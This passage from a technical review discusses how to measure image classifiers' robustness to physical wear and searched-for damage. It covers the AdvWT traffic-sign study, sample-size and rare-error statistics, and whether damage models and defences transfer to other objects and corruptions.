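The ordinary classifier is 91.3 per cent accurate on average and 1.3 per cent accurate in the worst case, with the same changes allowed in both cases. This comparison is cleaner than the one between real damage and damage found by search on signs, where the kind of damage also differed.

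The probabilistic training minimises conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. For each image, the program draws random noise and averages the losses over the share $\rho$ of draws where they are greatest. The resulting classifier does very well against random noise but scores only 0.7 per cent against a search for noise that fools it. That score would matter very little for damage that nobody chooses, and there this classifier would be the best of the three.

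In a simplified mathematical model, the same researchers showed why ignoring a few rare cases can help so much. When the classifier had to withstand every possible change, it lost accuracy, and adding more input values didn't restore it. When it could ignore any fixed share of changes, however small, the loss shrank towards zero as the number of input values grew. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this argument for requiring a classifier to withstand most changes rather than all of them. Real damage may not follow the bell curves used in the model, so the result is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work on rust.

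The middle measure needs many draws per object. Robey and colleagues drew 100 noisy versions of each image to calculate the average. If they used the same 100 for the 99 per cent criterion, an image passed if it had at most one error. An image with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would pass by chance about 19 per cent of the time.

Worst-case figures depend heavily on the region the search is allowed to cover. In Wong and Kolter's tests, an ordinary classifier got 67.0 per cent of corrupted photographs right. Searches in three regions, chosen to cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the corruptions as the simulator encoded them, lowered its accuracy to 20.1, 17.8 and 10.1 per cent. Reporting results for several region sizes is much more informative than reporting them for one.

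### What 450 tries can find

AdvWT tries up to 450 versions of each sign, so it can find errors that are rare in ordinary damage. If a share $p$ of random damage causes an error and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of random damage that causes an error | At least one error in 30 tries | At least one error in 450 tries |
|---|---|---|
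| 5% | 78.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.5% | 14.0% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 36.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.4% |

A classifier that reads 99 per cent of randomly damaged signs correctly could have an attack success rate of almost 99 per cent, because most signs would have at least one harmful pattern among the 450 tested. A sign on the road, however, has only one pattern of wear at a time.

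The calculation assumes that every sign has the same chance of failing, which is surely false. Suppose one sign in ten fails on 10 per cent of damage patterns and the others never fail. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 450 random tries will find errors on only 10 per cent of signs. For a given average error rate, the search succeeds most often when all signs are equally vulnerable.

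An attack's success rate alone is a poor guide to how often natural damage will cause errors. AdvWT's success rate averaged 91.4 per cent on one of the two datasets. If its tries had been random and independent, the average error on random damage could have been anything from about 0.5 per cent, if all signs were equally vulnerable, to 91.4 per cent, if some signs always failed and the rest never did.

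The 30 versions in AdvWT's first round are all similar, so they cover a smaller range of damage than 30 unrelated versions would. But AdvWT builds each later round on the best version so far, which lets it find damage that random tries would almost never produce.

Suppose a classifier fails only when one number in the damage code is more than 4 standard deviations above average. Random damage does this about 3 times in 100,000, so 450 random tries would find a failure only 1.4 per cent of the time. If the classifier's confidence falls steadily as the number rises, a guided search that gains half a standard deviation per round reaches 4 standard deviations in 8 rounds, or 240 tries. A failure found by guided search therefore doesn't establish even the lower limit of 0.5 per cent, because natural failure could be far rarer.

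None of this proves that natural damage rarely causes failures, and the ordinary sign classifier misread about one in ten signs with real damage. Testers have to measure these failures directly, using random damage and real objects.

### Why rare errors are close by

There is also a geometric reason for a search to succeed when random errors are rare. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied images with random noise added to each value. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and causes an error with probability $\mu$. For a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

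$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy image is much farther away, because the small changes to thousands of values add up. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it lies at a distance of about 5.54. An error rate of 1 per cent in large random changes therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

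Ford and colleagues found that the formula's prediction was close for most of their test images, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. In one example, a network misread 0.1 per cent of noisy versions of a photograph as a poodle. The noisy versions were 31.4 units from the original. The formula predicted an error 0.246 units from the original, and a search found one at 0.189 units.

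A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that at least half of all noisy images are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. The theorem should also apply to damage codes if their numbers follow independent bell curves, as AdvWT's training encourages. With a standard deviation of 1, the limits would be as follows.

| Random damage codes that cause an error | Greatest possible median distance to an error |
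|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 |

A code of 64 such numbers typically lies about 8 units from the average code, so all three distances are fairly short. Making natural errors a hundred times rarer would raise the limit only from 2.33 to 3.72. A better classifier could therefore misread very few signs on the road and still do badly against a search.

Ford and colleagues assumed that the correct answer stays the same whatever noise is added. That assumption is reasonable for moderate noise, but less so for damage that can remove half a digit. Some of the nearby "errors" in a damage code may come from signs too damaged for people to read.

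### How many images a test needs

To find out whether a difference like the one between 93.4 and 95.4 per cent accuracy in the sign study is real, testers need more images than one might expect. Suppose they test each classifier on its own set of images and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of images per classifier is

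$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. With 0.934 and 0.954, it comes to about 2,070 for each classifier, or 4,140 in total. Halving the difference would require roughly four times as many.

Testing both classifiers on the same images is more efficient. An image that both read correctly, or both misread, provides no evidence about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If $D$ is the share of images on which exactly one classifier is right and $d$ is the difference in accuracy, the number needed is about

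$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}$$

| Design | Images needed in total |
|---|---|
| Separate images for each classifier | 4,140 |
| Same images, with unrelated errors (10.6% disagreement) | 2,070 |
| Same images, 4% disagreement | 780 |
| Same images, 2% disagreement | 390 |

The same images are usually difficult for different classifiers, so the lower rows are more realistic than the second. The last row is the best possible case, in which the better classifier corrects some of the other's errors and makes no new ones. Irshad and colleagues presumably used the same signs for all their classifiers, and readers could judge the improvement much better from the number of disagreements than from the published percentages.

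These figures are for independent images. Ten photographs of one rusty sign are not independent, because they all show the same rust. If the results for photographs of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 photographs of 200 signs carry about as much information as one photograph each of 364 signs. Finding more signs is usually better than taking more photographs of each.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent tries, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below $3/n$. A random search that finds no errors in 450 tries therefore shows only that the error rate for that sign is below about 0.7 per cent. Measuring an error rate of one in a million to within about 10 per cent would take around 100 million random images.

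A statistical method called multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of a rare error with far fewer trials than simple random sampling. The program draws 1,000 random damage codes and keeps the 100 that bring the classifier closest to an error. It makes new codes from these by small random changes, accepting only changes that stay at least as close to an error and fit the natural distribution of damage. It then keeps the closest 10 per cent of the new codes and repeats the process. If it reaches actual errors after six steps, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Like AdvWT, this method searches for harmful damage, but it also estimates how unlikely that damage is. The estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, so if the simulator draws severe rust twice as often as it occurs, the result will be misleading however many codes the program tries.

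### From the computer to the object

Saving an image to a file can change the test result. Ford and colleagues tested a network on photographs with heavy noise, and it classified 57 per cent correctly when the program passed it the images directly. It got only 10 per cent right on the published versions of the same images, which had been saved as compressed JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference. Testers should therefore use the file format and compression that the system will receive in practice, for both clean and damaged images.

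Printing adds further changes, so every damaged print needs a clean print for comparison. The 2017 stop-sign tests included unaltered prints, and without them readers would have blamed every miss on the attack. Testers should also choose the distances, angles and lighting in advance and report an error rate over all the photographs, since a few selected photographs can show only that failure is possible.

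Damaging real objects avoids the limits of a flat print. Manufacturers already age paint in chambers with ultraviolet lamps and water sprays. Testers could age spare signs the same way, drop old phones and leave receipts on a sunny windowsill. Photographs from before and after the damage would provide the pairs that Wong and Kolter's checks need. But testers choose how much damage to cause, so these photographs can't replace a survey of how much damage objects pick up in daily use.

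### Testing again after retraining

Retraining on simulated damage can target either the average or the worst case. Robey, Hassani and Pappas compared three ways of choosing the damage: using several random versions, using only the most harmful of them, and using the classifier's gradients to find more harmful damage. For street signs, they trained a simulator on clean images and images with mild effects (level 2 of 5), then tested the retrained classifiers on stronger effects. The table compares classifiers retrained with the second method with an ordinary classifier that was also trained on the mild images.

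| Effect at level 5 | Ordinary training | Most harmful of 10 random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| Snow | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 74.8% |

Loss of colour is the closest of these to fading. The results are encouraging for anyone who can collect plenty of slightly worn objects but few badly worn ones. They are also a good reason to test the system on worse damage than any in the training set.

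Training a network for the worst case can lower its average accuracy. Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify materials in photographs of rooms under different lighting. A network trained directly on the real photographs got 45.2 per cent right under ordinary changes of lighting and 27.1 per cent under the most harmful lighting found by a search. A network trained against such a search got 41.7 per cent right under ordinary changes and 35.4 per cent under the most harmful lighting. If nobody is choosing the lighting to cause trouble, the first network is better, but it would look worse in a report that gave only worst-case results.

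After retraining, the search has to start again from the beginning, because the new system may classify the old images correctly but still fail on others. The search also has to be repeated after adding a defence that cleans up images before they are classified. Irshad and colleagues tested two such defences, and the better one raised accuracy on AdvWT's signs from below 5 per cent to 52.5 per cent on Hybrid, but lowered accuracy on clean signs to 91.7 per cent. They describe cleaning the altered signs and then classifying them, but don't mention a new search against the cleaner and classifier together. Such a search would probably find more errors, so 52.5 per cent may be too optimistic.

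After retraining, testers should also repeat the tests for every kind of damage on their list, including those the retraining wasn't meant to affect. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training against small changes found by search lowered accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. If a team keeps retraining until the results on one set of images look good, it has in effect trained on that set. The team should therefore keep some of the real damaged objects out of every step, including training the simulator, until it has settled on a final system.

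## Does what holds for traffic signs hold for other objects?

Irshad and colleagues tested only traffic signs, but they argue that their approach should work for other objects too, calling the principle of modelling plausible damage "broadly applicable". They reason that all physical objects degrade, that a generative model can learn the patterns in the damage, and that searching those patterns can therefore reveal weaknesses in other recognition systems. They acknowledge that their current design is specialised for signs and present its extension to other objects as future work.

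The argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Researchers must be able to rebuild the method for a new object, and the models that recognise that object must make errors when it is damaged. For the work on signs to be useful elsewhere, damage patterns learned from signs must also fit other surfaces, and training against one kind of damage must protect against others. There is fairly good evidence that a rebuilt method would find errors, but much less that damage patterns or defences carry over.

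On the Hybrid dataset, signs altered to fool one classifier also fooled the others 45 to 64 per cent of the time on average, depending on which classifier had guided the search. On GTSRB-HQ the range was 28 to 41 per cent. But all eight classifiers identify traffic signs, so these transfer rates aren't evidence about other objects, such as phones or fruit.

### Rebuilding the method for a new object

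The generator is unlikely to be the main obstacle to applying the method to other objects. StarGAN-v2 was first demonstrated on human and animal faces, so signs were already a new use for it, and none of the seven training losses is specific to signs. To adapt it, a researcher would collect photographs of clean and damaged examples of the new object and retrain the networks.

Collecting the photographs is harder. Irshad and colleagues describe large, labelled collections of real damage as scarce. The clean and damaged groups also need to be alike in every way except the damage, because the generator can learn any consistent difference between them. If the dusty faces came from a mine and the clean ones from an office, it might learn to add helmets and lamplight along with the dust. A face-recognition program could then fail because of a helmet, and the researchers might attribute the failure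 to the dust.

Irshad and colleagues also say that their model assumes an object is made of a single material, so it can't yet simulate objects that combine glass, metal and plastic, which wear differently. It also doesn't model changes in shape or how damage develops over time. At least one of these limits applies to most of the objects they propose.

| Object | Materials | Does the damage change the shape? | What the generator must leave unchanged |
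|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured phone | Glass, metal and plastic | Sometimes, if the frame bends | The details that distinguish one phone model from another |
| Faded document | Paper and ink | Not usually | Every character |
| Muddy animal | Skin and hair, with mud on top | Slightly, where the mud is thick | The markings that identify the animal |
| Rotten fruit | Skin and flesh | Yes, as the fruit sags | The kind of fruit, or its grade |
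| Dusty face | Skin and hair, with dust on top | No | The person's identity |

Faded documents seem the easiest extension, although the generator would have to preserve hundreds of small characters, compared with two or three large ones on a speed-limit sign. When it adds dust to a face, the result must look realistic and still show the same person, and a general comparison of image content may not guarantee that the person's identity is preserved.

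The search needs fewer changes. It lowers a sign classifier's confidence, but it could instead lower the similarity between two faces or the probability that a text-recognition model assigns to the correct amount. Rebuilding the method for several of these objects therefore seems feasible if someone collects suitable photographs and people check that the damaged objects are still recognisable.

### Whether other models would fail too

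A search can almost certainly find errors in models that recognise objects other than traffic signs. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built searches that adjusted simulated fog, snow and other disturbances to fool classifiers on 100 classes of animals and objects. Random disturbances had little effect, but those found by the searches produced confident errors, even though the snowflakes they found were fainter than the random ones.

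They scored each classifier on a scale called unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR). For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy under attack and ATA is the best accuracy that the researchers reached by training a network against that same attack. Suppose the specially trained networks score 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent at the six strengths, and an ordinary one scores 40, 20, 6, 0, 0 and 0. The totals are 330 and 66, so the ordinary network's UAR is 20.

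An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 15.8 against fog and 11.9 against snow, so vulnerability to searches for natural-looking disturbances is not limited to traffic signs. But the fog and snow searches used the classifier's gradients, which AdvWT doesn't need, and each had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer chosen in advance.

A search can probably find an error in nearly any ordinary classifier, but that reveals little about wear. Whether models for other objects also fail on damage that nobody searched for is a much more interesting question, and the answer varies. Cracked glass made most objects harder to detect, creased pages hurt some document readers badly and others hardly at all, and face paint caused many refusals only when it covered most of the face. No single error rate for "natural damage" would describe all of these systems, and the 90.1 per cent accuracy on naturally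 damaged signs is not a good estimate for any of them.

### Damage learned from one collection of signs

Traffic signs offer a limited test of whether a damage pattern learned from one object fits another. Irshad and colleagues trained the generator on one collection of signs and used it to damage signs from the two datasets on which they had trained the classifiers. The generator evidently doesn't need retraining for each new set of clean signs, at least when they resemble those in its training set.

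It is less clear that AdvWT's simulated damage resembles damage elsewhere. By the Fréchet inception distance (FID), its signs were almost three times as far from the external collection of damaged signs as from the researchers' own collection.

Natural Color Fool, which only changes colours, provides a rough control because it did not learn from the researchers' damaged signs. The gap between its score and AdvWT's widened from 11.55 to 17.70 on the external signs, where one would expect AdvWT's advantage to vanish if it had merely memorised its own collection. As a proportion, though, AdvWT's lead shrank from 31 to 20 per cent.

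These results suggest that some of the learned damage is common to both collections, but FID doesn't show which part. The generator might draw realistic rust but the wrong amount of fading. Comparing the two collections of real damaged signs directly would help show how well AdvWT could be expected to do. If they were as far from each other as AdvWT's signs are from the external ones, AdvWT would be doing as well as anyone could expect from a generator trained on only one of them.

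### What two pieces of copper have in common

A study of copper shows that little may carry over even within one material. In *What Will This Copper Look Like Later?*, Sriwaranon, Dendumrongkul and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on a recording of one specimen oxidising and tested them on a recording of another. One specimen was in a chamber that speeds up corrosion and the other was in open air. Each model predicted ten frames from the five before them, and the researchers compared its error with the error from copying the last of those five frames.

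Their own learned model, patinanet, contains a map of where corrosion is likely to begin. They compared it with three other trained networks and with a formula that needs no training. The formula treats every pixel in the same way. If $c_1$ is a pixel's colour in the first frame and $c_t$ its colour in a later one, the program finds the matrix $A_t$ and offset $b_t$ that best satisfy

$$c_t\approx A_t c_1+b_t$$

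across the whole picture. It then continues the trend in $A_t$ and $b_t$ along a straight line and applies the result to the last frame.

| Forecasting method | Trained on chamber, tested on open air | Trained on open air, tested on chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Colour formula (no training) | 13.4% less error | 50.6% less error |
| patinanet | 43.2% more | 72.3% more |
| Transformer | 100% more | 61.2% more |
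| Recurrent network | 344.5% more | 27.2% more |
| Network that predicts each future frame directly | 3,785% more | 311.5% more |

Every trained network did worse than copying the last frame, even though all of them had fitted their own recordings reasonably well. patinanet's map had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual corrosion on the specimen it was trained on, but 0.00 on the new one, because it had learned where that particular piece of copper corroded.

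Some of the failure may be due to differences between the recordings. The two specimens were in different positions in the frame, so a map tied to pixels would have missed even if both had begun to corrode at the same edge. The lighting and conditions also differed. Each recording had 810 test windows, but they overlapped so much that they amounted to only six independent ones. The formula's 50.6 per cent advantage is clearly above zero, but the 95 per cent interval for the 13.4 per cent figure runs from −13.9 to 51.8, which includes zero.

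Sriwaranon and colleagues conclude that specimens share an overall course of colour change but not the places where it begins. That is plausible, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that each specimen changed colour smoothly enough to extrapolate. The formula fits its colours to the first five frames of the new specimen and uses nothing from the old one, so its success doesn't show that both went through the same colours. Testing that would require fitting the colour change on one specimen and applying it to the other.

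If AdvWT applied a rust pattern learned from signs to another metal, the pattern would keep its colours, which may be wrong for that metal. Copper can turn gold, brown, blue and green as light interferes in its thin oxide film, whereas rust on steel is brown or orange. Sriwaranon and colleagues studied only copper and make no claim about other metals.

### Weathering models and cracks in walls

Computer-graphics researchers have often simulated weathering instead of learning what the result looks like. Sriwaranon and colleagues trace this work back to Dorsey and Hanrahan's model of patina (the coating that forms on old copper and bronze), which later researchers extended to damage caused by flowing water. An artist sets the parameters, and the program produces plausible ageing but doesn't predict how a particular object will age. Other researchers have measured how real surfaces age and found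 that a simple curve over time describes much of the change.

Such rules could well travel further than learned pictures. One of the standard laws of corrosion says that an oxide layer's thickness grows with the square root of time:

$$h(t)=\sqrt{kt}$$

where $k$ depends on the material and its surroundings. Doubling the thickness takes four times as long. The formula is the same for different metals that corrode in this way, but researchers have to measure $k$ for each. Similarly, a program that simulates flowing water can work out where streaks would form on a new shape, while a generator trained on flat signs has only seen where they form on signs. Neither rule would help much with a cracked phone or a rotten banana, which involve different physics.

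AdvWT's style code changes the look of the whole picture, while the generator's other learned values determine much of where the marks appear. The code has meaning only within the generator that learned it, so it can't simply be transferred to a new kind of object. Researchers could train one generator on several kinds of object, but they would still need damaged examples of those objects.

Crack detection may transfer more easily between objects, since thin dark lines occur in many materials. In *StructDamage*, Ijaz, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined 78,093 images from 32 collections of damaged walls, roads, bridges and other structures. They say that existing models trained on one domain often perform poorly in others. They trained fifteen kinds of network on the combined images. Twelve had an average F1 score above 0.96, and the best classified 98.62 per cent of images correctly.

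That high score is not evidence of transfer to a new surface. A fair test would train a network on cracks in, say, concrete, brick and tile, and then test it on asphalt. Even then, differences between cameras could distort the result. One of the concrete collections has pictures 227 pixels square, while a collection from historic buildings has pictures 3,456 pixels square, so cracks of the same width can look different. Ijaz and colleagues warn that mixing resolutions creates a distribution shift. These networks are also built to detect damage, as the phone-glass detectors were, rather than to ignore it.

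### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Perhaps the most useful transfer would be a defence that works against types of damage not included in training. Early results were bad. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, chair and truck. Networks trained on one distortion usually beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, but the training rarely improved their results on other distortions and sometimes made them worse.

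Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look quite similar to a person, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise. Training on a wider range of distortions barely helped. A network trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, got 11 to 14 per cent right on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6 per cent, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70 per cent.

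People did much better than ordinary networks on most of the distortions, even though they saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people have had no practice with many of these artificial distortions, so it must be possible to do well without specific training. Their networks were small by current standards and learned from a fraction of ImageNet, so the scores are out of date. But the experiment still gives clear reason not to assume that two kinds of damage affect a network in the same way because they look alike to us.

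Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to predict when such training will help. "Augmentation" is the usual name for altering training images, for example by rotating or recolouring them. They describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to the features that a network computes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

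Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. They then draw many training alterations $a$ and measure how close the nearest one comes to the average test corruption $c$:

$$d=\min_a\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

The researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, error tended to be lower when the distance between the training alterations and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, training on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur, although the training images contained none, but changing their colours did not help. The distance measure uses only the alteration nearest to the corruption because a few relevant examples can be enough. In one test, the researchers mixed impulse noise with motion blur in the training set, and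 errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then built a set of ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C to see whether popular defences worked beyond the usual test. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. The errors below are plain averages, not the scores relative to AlexNet mentioned earlier.

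| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment (a selected mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 2.0 of 3.1 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 1.9 of 5.7 points |
| AugMix (several simple alterations blended) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 5.3 of 8.9 points |
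| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 1.1 of 8.8 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 9.4 of 17.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost equal on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise, but by only about 2 on dark sparkles.

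The new set includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, roughly as mud or rust would. AutoAugment lowered the error on the checkerboard pictures from 49.4 to 43.8 per cent, perhaps because some of its alterations leave empty areas in a picture. Stylized-ImageNet raised the error to 52.8 per cent. A defence can therefore improve a classifier's average performance on damaged objects but make it worse at recognising objects with parts hidden.

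This work suggests that it may be more useful to group damage by how it changes a network's features than by the kind of object it is on. A scratch on a sign might then have more in common with a crack in a phone than with fading on the same sign. Researchers could test this hypothesis with Mintun and colleagues' distance before paying for a large collection of broken phones. They would also need to measure actual accuracy, because the distance predicted some results poorly, including those for changes in brightness.

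The results for real damaged signs fit the same explanation, since training on AdvWT damage helped more than training on generic corruptions. But the generic corruptions alone produced more than half of the improvement, apparently without using any information about wear.

### Defences against unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues asked the same question about changes found by search. They trained networks against the small pixel changes usual in this research, then tested them with six other attacks, including fog, snow and warping. The mUAR is the average of the six UAR scores. In the table, $L_\infty$ training limits how much any single value can change, and $L_2$ training limits the overall size of the change.

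| Training | Accuracy on clean images | UAR against $L_\infty$ attack | mUAR (six other attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, moderate strength | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, greatest strength | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, best strength | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together, greatest strength | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

A network trained only against small $L_2$ changes also became much better at withstanding warping and snow, which look very different. But stronger $L_\infty$ training improved the score on the attack used in training while lowering the scores on the others. A team that tested only against the attack it trained on would have mistaken this for steady progress. Training against both kinds of small change took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and added only 0.2 to the mUAR.

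$L_2$ training helped against every attack except fog, the one most like fading because it lowers contrast. Ford and colleagues had also found that training against small changes found by search badly reduced accuracy on low-contrast images. Both results make this kind of adversarial training an unpromising defence for faded signs and documents, though it may help against other damage.

Kang and colleagues also tested defences that involve no search. One of these, AugMix, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. $L_2$ training gave far more protection but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points.

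### From simulated damage to real photographs

Robustness that transfers from one simulated corruption to another may still not transfer to real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to simulated changes often carried over little or not at all to differences that arise naturally between collections of photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main method that improved robustness to these natural differences, but it helped only in several cases and still left a large gap.

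*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, offers evidence on the other side. DeepAugment randomly distorts the internal values of image-processing networks, then passes training pictures through them to alter the pictures in unusual ways. Combined with AugMix, it lowered ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 53.6. The paper treats such results as support for training on diverse alterations.

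Mintun and colleagues note that the two studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on simulated corruptions carry over to real ones, and suggest that both could be right. The studies used different simulated and real changes, and the simulated ones may have resembled the real ones in one study but not in the other. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though it fits their results well. If it is right, there is no general answer to whether simulated damage helps with real damage. It did help for signs in the one test that Irshad and colleagues ran.

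More recently, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared several augmentation methods on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain. Every method that sometimes produced pictures close to the originals improved overall robustness, and methods that did so more often helped more. StyleAug, which produced no such pictures, gave no improvement. These results are compatible with those of Mintun and colleagues, who measured distance from the test corruption rather than from the clean image. For wear, the two findings together suggest training on many lightly damaged objects as well as some with damage like the worst that the system will meet. A generator that produces only severe rust might help less than expected.

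Broad training data seems to protect models in a way that depends less on guessing the right damage in advance. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, and found no consistent drop in performance on their new corruptions. A model trained on a very large number of web pictures had an error of 38.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 39.2 per cent on the new set, while a small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5 to 41.1 per cent. More data helped less against searched attacks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training on about a billion images raised one network's mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0.

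Current models learn from even larger collections, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that everyday changes still disrupt them. It is also hard to define "transfer" for such models. A model that recognises a cracked phone may have applied what it learned from cracked windows, or it may have seen thousands of cracked phones. The difference may not matter to a user, but it matters for predicting how well the model will handle a rare kind of damage.

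### Reusing a model of weather

The best argument for reuse comes from Robey and colleagues, who train a classifier on images altered by a learned model of natural variation, such as snow. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a variation model can be reused on several new datasets without retraining and still provide high levels of robustness. If that also held for wear, one good model of dirt could help protect many classifiers. Each classifier would still need training, but nobody would have to collect damaged examples of every object.

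This doesn't contradict the failures described by Geirhos and colleagues. They asked whether a classifier trained on one distortion can handle a different one. Robey and colleagues kept the same kind of variation and applied it to different pictures, which is a much easier task, provided the variation looks similar on the new pictures.

The effect of weather often doesn't depend on the object, because haze and falling snow are between the object and the camera. Haze lowers the contrast of a dog and a stop sign in much the same way. The effect of a layer of dust is also partly independent of the object, as is that of a crack in the camera's lens, which affects whatever is seen through it. Rust and rot do depend on the object, since they come from its own material. A model of rust doesn't apply to a banana, and even for another piece of metal it would need to account for where water collects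 and what the paint is made of.

Among the proposed objects, reuse looks most promising for dust on faces and mud on animals, where the dirt lies on the surface. The added dirt would still have to follow the surface's shape and settle in its creases. Cracked screens are an intermediate case because a program could draw the same fracture over many phones but would have to change it where the glass meets the frame. For faded ink and rotten fruit, it would probably be better to start with new examples.

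### Known damage on a new object

A direct test would check whether a model can recognise a kind of damage from its training data on an object that appeared there only undamaged. The photographs in MIT-States suit this test because each is labelled with both an object and a state, such as cracked, rusty or mouldy, and many of the states occur with several objects. Researchers could train a model on cracked cups and intact phones, for example, and then test it on cracked phones.

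The usual score on such a test counts whether the model names the right pair of state and object. For damaged objects, it would be more useful to score the noun separately. A model that calls a cracked phone a "broken phone" has still recognised the object. If it answers "cracked window", it has recognised the damage but been misled by it about the object, which is the error that Irshad and colleagues are worried about.

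The results would also need a comparison with extra training pictures that show no damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained without any cracked objects recognises 95 per cent of intact phones and 80 per cent of cracked ones. If adding pictures of cracked cups and windows to its training raises the second figure to 90 per cent, the model has recovered two thirds of the loss. Adding the same number of pictures of intact cups and windows instead would show whether the improvement came from the cracks or just from more data.

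Researchers can't easily withhold a combination of object and damage from a large pretrained model, since they rarely know everything in its training data. They could train a smaller model from scratch on data without cracked phones, or test an unusual combination such as rust patterns printed on fruit. But an artificial combination brings back the problem of unrealistic damage, since a model could fail on rusty fruit because the image is absurd.
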